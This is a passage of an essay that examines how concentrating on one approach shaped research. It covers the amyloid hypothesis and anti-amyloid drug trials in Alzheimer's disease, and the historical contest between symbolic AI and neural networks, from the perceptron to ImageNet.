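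Hardy, whom Piller names as a member of the supposed cabal, made this argument in a reply on Alzforum's *The Bad Medicine of Doctored* (2025). He says that nobody replicated Lesné's result, that colleagues at meetings were soon deeply sceptical of it, and that the main reviews of the hypothesis, including his own, did not cite it. He estimates that the paper wasted several million dollars and some of several laboratories' time. He adds that the other frauds in the book concerned subjects such as Parkinson's disease and stroke. Hardy has an interest in the matter because he has consulted for Eisai and Eli Lilly, which sell the two amyloid drugs now in use, but anyone can check the dates and the missing citations.

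Bart De Strooper, a neuroscientist in London and Leuven, makes similar objections, although he doesn't defend the simple cascade. He called the toxic oligomer "an emperor in need of clothes" in 2012 and argued against the simple cascade in a 2016 review. He accuses Piller of using a few proven cases to discredit thousands of researchers. Science replied that nobody had successfully disputed the fundamental facts in Piller's reporting. Twenty-five researchers, including Selkoe, Aisen and Tansey, also signed a letter against Piller's account. Tansey had told Begley about the hostility to her work on inflammation, so a scientist can believe that the field was too narrow and still reject the claim that it rested on fraud.

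Hardy may understate the influence of Lesné's paper. Other papers have cited it more than 2,000 times, although some of those citations must come from people who doubted it. Piller reported that annual NIH support for work on amyloid oligomers in Alzheimer's rose from almost nothing in 2006 to $287 million in 2021. Other laboratories had reported toxic oligomers, so the paper cannot account for all of that increase, but it probably helped sustain this branch of amyloid research.

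Hardy says that unreliable papers used to "quietly die" when nobody could replicate them and scientists talked privately. Specialists could learn at meetings to ignore the result. But the original Nature paper was not retracted for 18 years, so a student or a researcher from another field would have had to find a critical review such as De Strooper's.

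## What the anti-amyloid drug trials showed

If amyloid-beta drives Alzheimer's disease, patients who take a drug that removes it should decline more slowly than patients who take a placebo. A failed trial counts heavily against the amyloid hypothesis only if the drug removed enough amyloid, of the harmful kind, early enough to matter, and did no harm that cancelled the benefit. When a drug failed, researchers who believed in the hypothesis could say that one of these conditions had not been met. Such an explanation is useful if it leads to a trial that could prove it wrong, but otherwise it only protects the hypothesis.

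### The drugs that failed

Drug companies targeted amyloid in two main ways. Some drugs block the enzymes that cut amyloid-beta out of APP. Others are antibodies, laboratory-made immune proteins that attach to amyloid-beta and help the body clear it.

Semagacestat blocked the enzyme that makes the second cut. According to *Alzheimer's Disease in the Era of Geroscience*, it worsened patients' thinking and daily functioning, and it was toxic to the rest of the body because the enzyme also cuts other essential proteins. The result showed that this enzyme was a bad target but left open whether amyloid causes the disease. Blocking the second cut also leaves more of C99, the fragment that Neve found to kill nerve cells, so her rival theory would predict harm too.

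Drugs that block the first cut should reduce both C99 and amyloid-beta. One of them, verubecestat, lowered amyloid-beta in the spinal fluid of people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's and reduced their plaques, but *Navigating the treatment landscape of Alzheimer's disease* reports that it did not slow their decline. Two similar drugs, lanabecestat and atabecestat, also failed. These results count against both fragments as drug targets, at least once people have symptoms.

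The first antibodies to reach large final-stage trials did no better. Bapineuzumab reduced plaques on brain scans, especially at higher doses, but *Monoclonal antibodies and small molecules* reports that it did not benefit patients in either of two large trials. Solanezumab, which attaches to single amyloid-beta molecules rather than plaques, failed in two trials with more than 2,000 patients and then in a third with milder cases. *Unraveling the Gordian knot* reports that crenezumab failed in two trials in 2019. Gantenerumab removed a significant amount of plaque but did not benefit thinking, according to *Biologics as Therapeutical Agents Under Perspective Clinical Studies for Alzheimer’s Disease*.

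Aducanumab cleared plaques well, but its two final-stage trials gave opposite results on whether it helped patients. The US Food and Drug Administration still approved it in 2021 through an accelerated process that accepts a proxy for patient benefit, in this case less amyloid in the brain. The manufacturer later withdrew it from the market.

Alzheimer's drugs usually failed, whether or not they targeted amyloid. *Navigating the treatment landscape* counts 244 drugs in trials from 2002 to 2012. Only memantine, which does not target amyloid, won approval. Roughly a third of the trials in those years targeted amyloid, so many drugs with other targets must have failed too.

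### Too late, the wrong form, or too little

Haass and Selkoe (2022), in *If amyloid drives Alzheimer disease, why have anti-amyloid therapies not yet slowed cognitive decline?*, defend the amyloid hypothesis by asking whether the drugs did "too little, too late". In families with inherited Alzheimer's, amyloid deposits can appear more than 20 years before patients' thinking declines. The Icelandic gene variant that protects against the disease lowers amyloid-beta for life, which is very different from treating someone in their seventies for 18 months. They also regard small soluble clusters of amyloid-beta as a principal harmful form, which would explain why an antibody against single molecules failed.

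*Inconsistencies and Controversies Surrounding the Amyloid Hypothesis of Alzheimer's Disease* argued in 2014 that each failed trial cast more doubt on the hypothesis. *Reasons for Failed Trials of Disease-Modifying Treatments for Alzheimer Disease*, a 2019 review, considered whether the doses were unsuitable, but also whether researchers had chosen the wrong main target.

How much a run of failures should count against the amyloid hypothesis depends on whether the trials shared a fault. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that removing amyloid helps patients. If it does help, each trial still has a 50 per cent chance of failing because of a fault in the drug or the design. If it does not, each trial has a 97.5 per cent chance of failing. After five failures, the doctor's confidence should fall to 8 per cent if each trial's chance of a fault was independent. It should fall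 only to 57 per cent if there was instead one 50 per cent chance of a shared fault, such as treating everyone too late, that would ruin all five trials. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why "too late" was such a powerful defence of the hypothesis.

Companies tested whether earlier treatment would work. They moved from patients with moderate dementia to milder cases, and solanezumab and crenezumab still failed. The A4 trial then gave solanezumab to people who had amyloid in their brains but no symptoms, and the drug failed again. A4 should have succeeded if late treatment had been the only problem, but defenders of the amyloid hypothesis could still say that solanezumab attached to the wrong form of amyloid. A decisive trial would have to combine early treatment with a drug that clears plaques thoroughly.

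### Lecanemab and donanemab

Two newer antibodies gave the first consistent benefits. Lecanemab binds preferentially to soluble clusters of amyloid-beta, although it also clears plaques, while donanemab binds to a form found mainly in established plaques. *Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies in Early Alzheimer Disease* (Demir and Karakuş Dilbaz, 2026) reviews the main trial of each. In both, researchers randomly assigned people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia to the drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor staff were supposed to know who was receiving the drug.

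The Clinical Dementia Rating Sum of Boxes (CDR-SB) covers memory, orientation, judgement, community life, home life and personal care. Scores run from 0 to 18, with higher scores indicating worse impairment (*Amyloid-beta antibody treatment in Alzheimer’s disease*). The CDR-SB was the main outcome for lecanemab and a secondary one for donanemab.

| | Lecanemab (Clarity AD) | Donanemab (TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2) |
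|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,795 | 1,736 |
| Length | 18 months | 76 weeks |
| Less worsening than placebo on CDR-SB | 0.45 points | 0.70 points |
| The same difference as a percentage | 27 | about 29 |
| Brain swelling, drug and placebo (per cent) | 12.6 and 1.7 | 24.0 and 2.1 |
| Swelling with symptoms, drug and placebo (per cent) | 2.8 and 0 | 6.1 and 0.1 |
| Bleeding on scans, drug and placebo (per cent) | 17.3 and 9.0 | 31.4 and 13.6 |
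| Deaths, drug and placebo (per cent) | 0.7 and 0.8 | 1.9 and 1.1 |

The table cannot show which drug is better, because the two trials enrolled different patients. Most of the swelling and bleeding caused no symptoms, but investigators attributed three deaths in the donanemab group to treatment, and one in the placebo group. The risk depends heavily on the APOE gene. Among people with two copies of its ε4 variant, 33 per cent on lecanemab and 41 per cent on donanemab had swelling. In a later trial, raising the dose of donanemab more gradually cut the overall rate of swelling from 24 to 16 per cent.

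Infusion reactions were also more common with both drugs. Some participants and relatives may therefore have guessed who was getting the drug, and CDR-SB scores depend partly on what they tell the interviewer. This could have inflated the benefit a little, but these figures don't show by how much.

Follow-up studies suggest that the benefit lasts. *Donanemab in early symptomatic Alzheimer’s disease* (2026) reports that the benefit grew over three years. After the placebo period, however, researchers had to compare early starters with late starters or with patients outside the trial, which is weaker evidence.

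### Why 27 per cent and 0.45 points are the same result

Over 18 months, the average CDR-SB score worsened by 1.66 points with placebo and 1.21 points with lecanemab. The difference of 0.45 points is 27 per cent of the decline with placebo and 2.5 per cent of the full 18-point scale. Advocates of the drug tend to quote the first percentage and critics the second.

Both the relative and the absolute figures can mislead. The relative figure depends on how fast the placebo group declined, so the same 0.45 points would be a 50 per cent slowing if that group had worsened by only 0.9 points. The absolute figure is limited because participants started at about 3.2 points and had little time to get worse. A drug that stopped all decline would have made a difference of 1.66 points, or 9 per cent of the scale.

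If decline is steady, the placebo group reached a loss of 1.21 points after about 13 months and the lecanemab group reached it after 18, so the drug delayed decline by about five months over a year and a half. This average doesn't show how the benefit was spread among patients. Each of the six domains is scored in steps of at least half a point, so a difference of 0.45 could mean that nearly everyone finished half a point better, or that fewer than half of the patients finished a full point better and the rest gained nothing.

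The case for early treatment also looks stronger in relative than in absolute terms. On the trial's main scale, the iADRS, which runs from 0 to 144, donanemab slowed decline by 35 per cent in people with low or medium levels of tau and by 22 per cent in all participants, including those with high levels. The absolute differences were closer, at 3.25 and 2.92 points, and on the CDR-SB they were 0.67 and 0.70. Patients with less tau declined more slowly even without the drug, so a similar difference in points was a larger percentage of their decline.

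Whether patients would notice such differences is disputed. *Monoclonal antibodies against beta-amyloid protein (lecanemab and donanemab) should not be used* notes that donanemab's 2.92-point difference is below the trial's own threshold of 5 to 9 points for a meaningful change. That threshold applies to individual patients, so it is a demanding standard for an average, which doesn't show how many patients reached it. Still, neither drug restored any lost ability, and patients need regular infusions and repeated brain scans.

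### The Cochrane dispute

In April 2026 Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, published *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, an analysis of 17 trials with 20,342 participants. It called the effect on thinking and dementia severity after 18 months "trivial" and the effect on daily functioning small at best. Brain swelling occurred in 119 of every 1,000 people given an antibody, compared with 12 of every 1,000 given placebo. The review found no increase in deaths or other serious harms, and recommended that future research focus on mechanisms other than amyloid. It also noted that drug companies had funded every trial.

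Other researchers objected that the reviewers had combined very different drugs. Applied Clinical Trials' *Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field* (2026) reports that 12 of the 17 trials tested drugs that missed their main goals, three tested aducanumab, and only two tested lecanemab or donanemab. De Strooper said that the analysis "turns therapeutic progress into statistical noise". For example, if all 17 trials had equal weight and the drugs in the other 15 trials had no effect, the average benefit on CDR-SB would be 0.07 points, even though lecanemab and donanemab gave 0.45 and 0.70.

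The objection holds for the approved drugs. An average over drugs that nobody can now prescribe is a poor guide for a patient deciding whether to take lecanemab. It is more useful to a company deciding whether to develop another anti-amyloid antibody, although the amount of amyloid each drug removed still matters. Jonathan Schott, a neurologist at University College London, said that many of the pooled drugs had little or no effect on amyloid, so their failures are weak evidence about whether removing it works.

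Removing the failed drugs from the analysis would not end the argument. Robert Howard, a psychiatrist at UCL, said that the benefits in individual trials were generally about 2 per cent of the tests' range, and reached statistical significance only because the trials were so large. Regulators have accepted these small benefits as worthwhile. Britain's medicines regulator licensed both drugs. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises on what the health service should pay for, had rejected them, and was consulting on new draft guidance when The Pharmaceutical Journal published *Amyloid-targeting Alzheimer’s drugs ‘probably’ not effective*. Hardy, who has consulted for both manufacturers, told the journal that the drugs show that Alzheimer's can be slowed.

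Sources also disagree about whether amyloid removal correlates with benefit, which bears more directly on the amyloid hypothesis. In Cochrane's *Anti-amyloid Alzheimer’s drugs show no clinically meaningful effect*, Edo Richard, the review's senior author, says it does not. But Demir and Karakuş Dilbaz cite comparisons in which trials with more amyloid removal also had more benefit and more swelling. Trials differ in many other ways, so this does not prove that the removal caused the benefit, but it is roughly what the hypothesis predicts.

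### What became of the three explanations

Lecanemab and donanemab gave some support to the claim that earlier drugs had removed too little amyloid. Lecanemab lowered amyloid by 59 centiloids compared with placebo, on a scale where 0 is typical of young healthy brains and 100 of Alzheimer's patients. Donanemab lowered it by about 88, and both drugs slowed decline. A later analysis of the donanemab trial sorted 1,582 participants into ten groups by the lowest amyloid level they reached after treatment. According to epocrates' *Lower amyloid levels after donanemab tied to slower Alzheimer’s progression* (2025), the lowest level reached accounted for 87 per cent of the variation between groups in decline on the CDR-SB, a dementia scale. But averaging within groups hides most of the differences between individuals, and people whose amyloid clears easily may have had milder disease to begin with.

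However, removing too little amyloid cannot explain why patients kept getting worse. By the end of the donanemab trial, 76 per cent of patients on the drug had amyloid below the trial's threshold for clearance, yet the treated group still declined 78 per cent as much as the placebo group on the main scale. Patients whose amyloid has already been cleared can gain little from more thorough removal.

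The trial results fit reasonably well with the explanation that solanezumab failed because it targeted the wrong form of amyloid. Solanezumab attaches to single molecules, while the drugs that worked attach to larger clusters or plaques. It is still unclear which of those two forms matters, because lecanemab and donanemab prefer different forms, but both clear plaques and both have modest benefits.

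Any claim that removing amyloid could do much more therefore rests mainly on the argument that patients in the trials were treated too late. Eli Lilly is testing its drug donanemab in people aged 55 to 80 who have signs of Alzheimer's pathology but no symptoms. The registry entry, *A Donanemab (LY3002813) Study in Participants With Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease (TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3)*, lists an estimated 2,996 participants, who may stay in the study for more than six years. As of January 2026, it gave November 2027 as the expected end of the main data collection. In September 2026, Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* still described the trial as exploring whether early detection could delay the disease.

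*A light at the end of the tunnel* describes other researchers' ongoing trials of lecanemab in people with raised amyloid but normal thinking, and in families with inherited Alzheimer's. Lilly is also studying a newer antibody, remternetug, in people with mild or no impairment.

TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 can test the amyloid hypothesis in a way A4 could not, because donanemab clears plaques and the drug in A4 did not. If the trial fails despite clearing them, defenders could still argue that treatment should have begun 20 years before symptoms. That might be true, but testing it would take decades, and in the meantime almost no result could count against the hypothesis. If the trial succeeds, it will seem much more likely that the earlier trials failed because treatment began too late.

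### Lowering tau instead

Tau, the protein in the tangles, tracks patients' symptoms more closely than amyloid does. *Alzheimer's Disease in the Era of Geroscience* reports that the first antibodies against tau targeted the protein outside cells and gave no consistent benefit. Biogen's drug diranersen reduces tau production, so it also lowers the amount inside cells. Like the amyloid hypothesis, the tau hypothesis has had failed drugs, an explanation that they targeted the wrong form of the protein, and then a new test.

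*Anti-Tau Agent Diranersen Slows Cognitive Decline Across Multiple Endpoints* (Meglio, 2026) reports the results of that test, a trial called CELIA. Researchers randomly assigned 416 people with early Alzheimer's to placebo or one of three dose schedules, injected into the spinal fluid. The main question was whether higher doses would slow decline more over 18 months, and they did not. People on the lowest dose worsened by 0.54 points less on the CDR-SB scale than those on placebo, a 26 per cent reduction, compared with 14 and 9 per cent for the two higher schedules. All three schedules lowered tau in the spinal fluid by 50 to 65 per cent. None had any effect on a separate scale of daily activities.

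The lowest-dose group had only 60 people, and picking the best of three groups after seeing the results tends to exaggerate its effect. In May 2026 Biogen could not explain why that dose had done best, according to BioCentury's *Biogen finds Alzheimer's path for tau ASO despite mixed data* (2026). Higher doses may have caused harm that offset the benefit. Serious adverse events were most common on the most intensive schedule, at 23 per cent. Biogen plans a larger trial.

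In November Biogen (2026) announced that the lowest dose's advantage had grown to 1.09 points, or 38 per cent, after two years. By then all participants knew they were taking the drug, and those from the placebo group had received one dose or none. Hanul Bhandari, a neurologist interviewed in *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026), called the result encouraging but said larger trials had to confirm it.

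A drug that misses its goal at this stage can still succeed. Lecanemab also missed the main goal of its mid-sized trial, reaching a 64 per cent probability of a worthwhile effect at 12 months when 80 per cent was required, but it succeeded in a larger trial. Diranersen's success would not refute the amyloid hypothesis, since tau is the third step of Hardy and Higgins's cascade. The ADDF, a charity that funds Alzheimer's drugs, notes in *New Diranersen Data at CTAD Mark Continued Progress Toward Combination Therapies* (2026) that diranersen lowered tau without affecting amyloid, and suggests pairing it with an amyloid drug. Even if diranersen's 18-month result holds up, it is about the same size as lecanemab's, so there is not yet evidence that the leading alternative would have served patients much better.

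### Causes, drug targets and proxy measures

Removing the cause of a disease does not always help once the disease has developed. Smoking causes lung cancer, but quitting does not remove the tumour. Amyloid may likewise start Alzheimer's but matter less once tangles have spread and nerve cells have died. A drug can also help without targeting a cause. Memantine treats symptoms but does not act on amyloid or any other known cause.

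Both sides of the amyloid debate have sometimes confused what causes Alzheimer's with what treats it. The genetic evidence shows that faults in APP processing can start the disease, but not that an antibody will help a 75-year-old who already has symptoms. The failed trials showed that particular drugs did not help particular patients, which is much weaker evidence against amyloid as a cause than against those drugs as treatments. The hypothesis may be right about how Alzheimer's begins and still be a disappointing guide to treating it.

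Measuring amyloid helps researchers interpret a failed trial. When verubecestat lowered amyloid and patients did no better, researchers learned something about the amyloid hypothesis, whereas they learn mostly about the drug when it fails without lowering amyloid. But lower amyloid does not reliably predict a benefit to patients. Verubecestat, bapineuzumab, gantenerumab, aducanumab, lecanemab and donanemab all reduced plaques, but only lecanemab and donanemab have consistently slowed decline, and only modestly. Lower cholesterol has been a more reliable proxy in heart disease.

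Amyloid removal was an unreliable proxy even for changes in tau, where an effect should appear next if removing amyloid interrupts the disease. *Amyloid antibody therapy for early-stage Alzheimer's disease* reports that scans showed no significant difference in tau between the donanemab and placebo groups, although blood markers of tau did improve.

Accepting amyloid as a proxy can also favour the dominant approach. Under the rule the FDA applied to aducanumab, a company could win approval by showing that its drug shrank plaques. A company with a drug against inflammation or infection could not use that route unless its drug reduced amyloid too.

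## Symbolic AI and the setback and return of neural networks

The history of artificial intelligence gives some evidence of what a field loses by concentrating on one approach, because the approach that lost the first contest for money and prestige won a later one. The first winner was symbolic AI, which builds intelligent programs from explicit symbols and hand-written rules. In the mid-1950s, for example, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote a program that proved theorems in logic. The rival approach, connectionism, uses networks of simple units that learn the strengths of their connections from examples. Its best-known machine was the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt developed at Cornell in the late 1950s.

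*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), which draws on interviews with many of the researchers and officials involved, describes how the perceptron worked. The first full machine had a grid of 400 light sensors, 512 intermediate units and 8 output units. Each intermediate unit had fixed connections to at most 40 sensors and fired if its inputs added up to more than a threshold. Only the connections from the intermediate units to the outputs could change. When the machine gave a wrong answer, it adjusted the connections from the units that had fired. Rosenblatt proved that if any set of connection strengths could do the task, this procedure would find one after a finite number of corrections.

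### The Navy's money and ARPA's

In July 1958 the US Navy's research office announced its support for Rosenblatt, and the New York Times reported that the Navy expected his machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. In the actual demonstration, a simulated perceptron only learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right, and was correct in 97 of 100 trials. Some histories blame this publicity for the backlash that followed, but symbolic researchers made equally bold promises. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes Simon's 1960 forecast that in much less than 25 years machines would be able to replace people in any job in an organisation.

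The larger difference was in who funded the work. Marvin Denicoff, then an official in the Navy's research office, told Olazaran that his office could offer about $40,000 to $50,000, while the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a new Defense Department agency, could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. If one approach had a Navy grant of $45,000 and the other an ARPA grant of $300,000, the effective number of approaches would be 1.3. With an ARPA grant of $1 million, it would be 1.1. Denicoff was recalling events from more than twenty years earlier, but Communications of the ACM also reports that ARPA spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford. The agencies did not divide neatly by approach, since the Navy also funded the early work of Marvin Minsky, who led symbolic AI at MIT.

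ARPA awarded this money without formal competitive review. J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of its computing office, had taught at MIT and later returned there to run an ARPA-funded project that included Minsky's group. A few ARPA officials could concentrate a field on one approach much faster than the funding loop at NIH, where an approach gains ground one panel at a time. The officials often judged well, and their office funded early work on computer graphics and the network that became the internet. But a researcher they doubted had few other sources of funding.

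Rosenblatt was one of these. Denicoff said that Rosenblatt failed to attract ARPA's kind of money because he did not offer a large practical benefit. Rosenblatt also had no security clearance because he had taken part in a peace movement during the Korean War, but the Navy worked with him anyway. A Cornell colleague remembered his finances differently. At a tribute after Rosenblatt's death in 1971, the colleague said that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until Congress required military research to have direct military relevance. Rosenblatt was also studying memory in rats, so this figure may cover more than perceptron research. Congress imposed the rule in the budget for 1970, and Denicoff was sure that the shortage began well before then.

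### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky had worked on neural networks himself before he turned to symbols. In 1963 he and the mathematician Seymour Papert set out to establish what perceptrons could not do. Both later said competition for funds partly motivated them, since they thought neural network researchers were wasting money on bigger machines. They published the results in 1969 as *Perceptrons*.

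The best-known limit applies to a single threshold unit with two inputs, each either 0 or 1. The unit multiplies the inputs by weights w₁ and w₂, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold t. To compute the function "exclusive-or", it has to output 1 when exactly one input is 1, which imposes four conditions:

1. Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ t.
2. Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ > t.
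3. Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ > t.
4. Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Because t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the fourth condition. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot find any.

One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. Suppose this unit fires only when both inputs are 1, and then sends the output a signal of −2. Both inputs also connect directly to the output with a weight of 1, and the output's threshold is 0.5. A single active input gives a total of 1, so the output fires. Two active inputs give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it does not fire. This was already known in 1969. J. K. Hawkins had discussed exclusive-or and the need for intermediate layers in a 1961 review.

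Rosenblatt's machine already had an intermediate layer, so Minsky and Papert needed more general theorems. They asked how many inputs the intermediate units must look at, and called the smallest number that suffices the "order" of a task. Their parity theorem concerns the task of deciding whether the number of active inputs is odd. It states that at least one unit must look at every input. The proof has four steps:

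1. Any perceptron can be rewritten, without raising its order, so that each intermediate unit fires only when all the inputs in some particular group are active.
2. Parity depends on how many inputs are active and not on which ones. A perceptron that computes parity therefore still works if someone shuffles its inputs, and so does the average of all the shuffled versions. In that average, all groups of the same size have the same weight.
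3. When m inputs are active, the number of fully active groups of size k is m(m − 1)…(m − k + 1)/k!, a polynomial in m of degree k. The total signal reaching the output is therefore a polynomial in m, and its degree is no higher than the perceptron's order.
4. To compute parity for n inputs, this total must switch from one side of the threshold to the other each time m rises by one, from 0 to n. A polynomial that crosses a level n times has a degree of at least n, so the order must be n.

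Minsky and Papert also studied whether a perceptron can tell if a figure is all in one piece. In the simplest version of their argument, each intermediate unit takes input from only a small area, so none covers both ends of a long figure. Suppose a figure is in two pieces, and changing either end would join them, but changing both would leave it in two pieces. For the perceptron to be right, each change alone must raise the total signal above the threshold. Because no unit depends on both ends, the two increases add up, so making both changes raises the signal further still and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as one piece. An ordinary computer program can give the right answer with very little memory by tracing the figure step by step, and this comparison was a serious argument for symbolic AI.

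### What they did not prove

These theorems cover perceptrons with one layer of adjustable connections. Minsky and Papert did not prove that networks with several adjustable layers were weak or impossible to train. Their "intuitive judgement" was that the extension to several layers was "sterile", but they acknowledged that someone might discover "some powerful convergence theorem" for such networks. With more layers, a network can compute parity using units that take only two signals each. It computes the exclusive-or of the first two inputs, then the exclusive-or of that result and the third input, and so on.

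*Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a chapter of university course notes, contrasts the pair's theorems about perceptrons with the conclusions researchers drew from them. Minsky and Papert proved that perceptrons of limited order cannot detect connectedness, and readers concluded that neural networks were useless for vision. In 1969 nobody knew an efficient way to train a multilayer network, and readers concluded that none existed.

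### Olazaran's case against the official history

Olazaran argues that the story of a decisive refutation came from symbolic AI's victory and cannot explain it. He restated the argument in Olazaran (1993) and in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996). In his view, scientists can always interpret a result in more than one way, and a controversy ends when one side has gathered so much money and so many allies that the other can no longer get its interpretation accepted.

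His evidence begins with Rosenblatt, who published a list of fifteen open problems in 1962. He described separating a figure from its background and recognising relations such as "inside" as the most baffling. Minsky and Papert turned known difficulties into theorems, but neural network researchers did not think these difficulties ruled out the whole approach. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that people also cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, so a model of human perception ought to fail at parity. He added that enthusiasts had always seen the simple perceptron as a first step towards networks with several layers.

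The dates also count against the usual story. The two main projects besides Rosenblatt's, led by Bernard Widrow at Stanford University and Charles Rosen at the nearby Stanford Research Institute (SRI), had both stopped working on neural networks by about 1966, three years before *Perceptrons* appeared. The book therefore cannot have driven them out, though Minsky's earlier criticisms might have contributed to their decisions. He had been making them at conferences since the late 1950s and had occasionally advised the SRI group.

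Symbolic researchers also controlled much of the field's prestige. *Computers and Thought* (1963), the field's most important early collection of papers, left out neural networks, and its editors openly defended their "bias" on the ground that the approach had made barely discernible progress. Four of the first ten winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, worked on AI, and all four favoured the symbolic approach. At the main AI conference of 1977, at least six of the nine invited papers came from people who had attended the field's founding workshop in 1956, or from their students or students' students.

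In 1976 Newell and Simon wrote that, apart from the evidence they had already discussed, the main support for the symbolic approach was the absence of specific competing hypotheses. This is a no-alternatives argument, but researchers had done little to look for alternatives. ARPA had put its money elsewhere, two of the three main neural network groups had dissolved, and Rosenblatt was dead. The absence of rivals was therefore weak evidence by the reasoning that Dawid and his colleagues formalised, and the later success of neural networks supports this conclusion.

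Part of Olazaran's conclusion follows from his starting assumption that technical superiority results from how a controversy ends and never causes that ending. Given this assumption, no evidence could have led him to say that the symbolic side won because it had better machines. His interviews do not depend on the assumption, and several support a more ordinary explanation.

### Too few methods and too little computing power

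All three neural network groups tried to train networks with more than one adjustable layer, and none found a satisfactory method. Widrow said that his group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded", and that this was his main reason for leaving the field. Rosen called the problem "most critical". The groups got stuck in the first half of the 1960s, while they still had funding and before the supposed refutation appeared.

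Their standard of success may have made the problem look more hopeless than it was. In 1962 Widrow described a procedure for two adjustable layers that had worked well in experiments on a small network, but he could not offer a guarantee like the one for a single layer. The method that eventually revived neural networks has no such guarantee either. Researchers in the 1980s accepted a procedure that usually worked, so the change was partly in what counted as an answer.

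The computers were a harder constraint. Symbolic programs suited the machines of the time because a short program can reuse a small arithmetic unit and a few instructions. A neural network needs every one of its weights each time it produces an answer, and memory was expensive. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the early 1990s, had a network of roughly 20,000 weights and took about 20 trillion arithmetic operations to train. The fastest computers of the mid-1960s performed about a million operations a second, so a single training run would have taken one of them about 230 days. A special circuit board that updated 10,000 weights 10,000 times a second would have needed a little over two days, but someone would have had to pay for it without knowing of a training method that made it worthwhile.

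Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt for the Navy, told Olazaran that a large perceptron would have been pointless in the 1960s, even with more money. Denicoff similarly said that large sums do not always make the difference. Both men had an interest in defending their office's decisions. Still, nobody has identified a machine that would have changed the outcome and that Rosenblatt could have built with ARPA's money and the methods he had.

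Funding mattered more after the technical difficulties appeared. When the SRI group ran out of money and ideas for neural networks, it hired one of Minsky's former students, learned the programming language that symbolic researchers used, and proposed a mobile robot. Persuading ARPA took eighteen months to two years, partly because some of the people Rosen had to convince disliked perceptrons. The group then became a leading symbolic AI laboratory. The setback might have lasted only a few years, but it became permanent for these researchers because the next available grant was for symbolic AI.

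### Where the work survived

AI as a whole grew in the 1970s. Communications of the ACM reports that membership of the main AI interest group in the American computing society rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. Neural network research missed this growth and survived mostly among people who did not call their work AI. Widrow applied his rule for training single units to telephone lines and antennas. Engineers at Bell Laboratories used it to cancel echoes on long-distance calls, and it also let modems adjust themselves to each line. When he spoke to Olazaran, Widrow thought it was probably the most widely used adaptive algorithm in the world. Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the phrase "AI winter" because AI is a collection of applications that keep developing when funders lose interest, and Widrow's rule is a good example.

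A few people, such as the mathematician Stephen Grossberg, kept studying neural networks as models of the brain. The revival came largely from outside the AI laboratories. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield showed how a network could store and recover memories. In 1986 the psychologist David Rumelhart, with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, popularised back-propagation, a way to train several layers at once. Paul Werbos had described the method in a doctoral thesis in 1974, but few people noticed.

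Back-propagation depends on replacing the threshold with a smooth curve. With a threshold, a tiny change in a weight usually changes nothing, so an error gives no clue about which way to move the weight. With a smooth curve, every weight affects the final error a little, and calculus gives the size of the effect. The network first produces an answer, and the method measures how much the error would change if the input to each output unit changed slightly. It then works backwards. For an intermediate unit j, the corresponding figure is

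δⱼ = f′(aⱼ) × Σₖ wⱼₖ δₖ

Here aⱼ is the total input to unit j, f′ is the slope of the smooth curve at that point, wⱼₖ is the weight from unit j to a unit k in the next layer, and δₖ is the value already calculated for unit k. Each weight into unit j then changes slightly, in proportion to δⱼ and to the signal it carries, in the direction that reduces the error. The process can stop at a poor solution, and for years many researchers overestimated this danger.

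Symbolic AI was losing its backers at about the same time. Companies had spent heavily on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, but the market collapsed in the late 1980s. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) compared citations to about 106,000 publications on neural networks with citations to about 66,000 on symbolic methods. It found symbolic work ahead from the early 1960s and neural networks clearly ahead again from the mid-1990s.

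Yet Hinton and his allies remember the years around 2000 as a second lean period. Their memory can be consistent with the citation counts, because the counts include engineers in many fields who used small networks as a tool, while the researchers who set the fashion in machine learning had moved to other methods. One favourite was the support vector machine, whose training problem has a single best solution, a kind of guarantee that neural networks lacked. Networks with many layers were also hard to train with the data and computers available.

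Hinton had moved to Toronto in 1987, partly because he did not want to depend on American military money. In 2004 the non-profit Canadian Institute for Advanced Research started a programme, led by Hinton, that brought together a small group of like-minded researchers, including Yann LeCun in New York and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal. The institute paid for meetings and collaboration when few funders would support work on neural networks. A single funder whose priorities differ from the others' can keep an approach going, as the larger agencies in Britain or the United States could have done in the 1960s.

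In 2012 Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a neural network in the ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on 1.2 million labelled examples. Their official error rate was 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. A French researcher told Cardon and colleagues that the leading figures in computer vision, whom he recalled as wanting to understand and explain each step of a program, were "floored". The systems the network beat already learned from data but relied on visual features that experts had designed by hand, which suggests that symbolic AI was no longer the main rival. Neural networks soon dominated AI, as symbolic methods once had.

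### How many years the concentration cost

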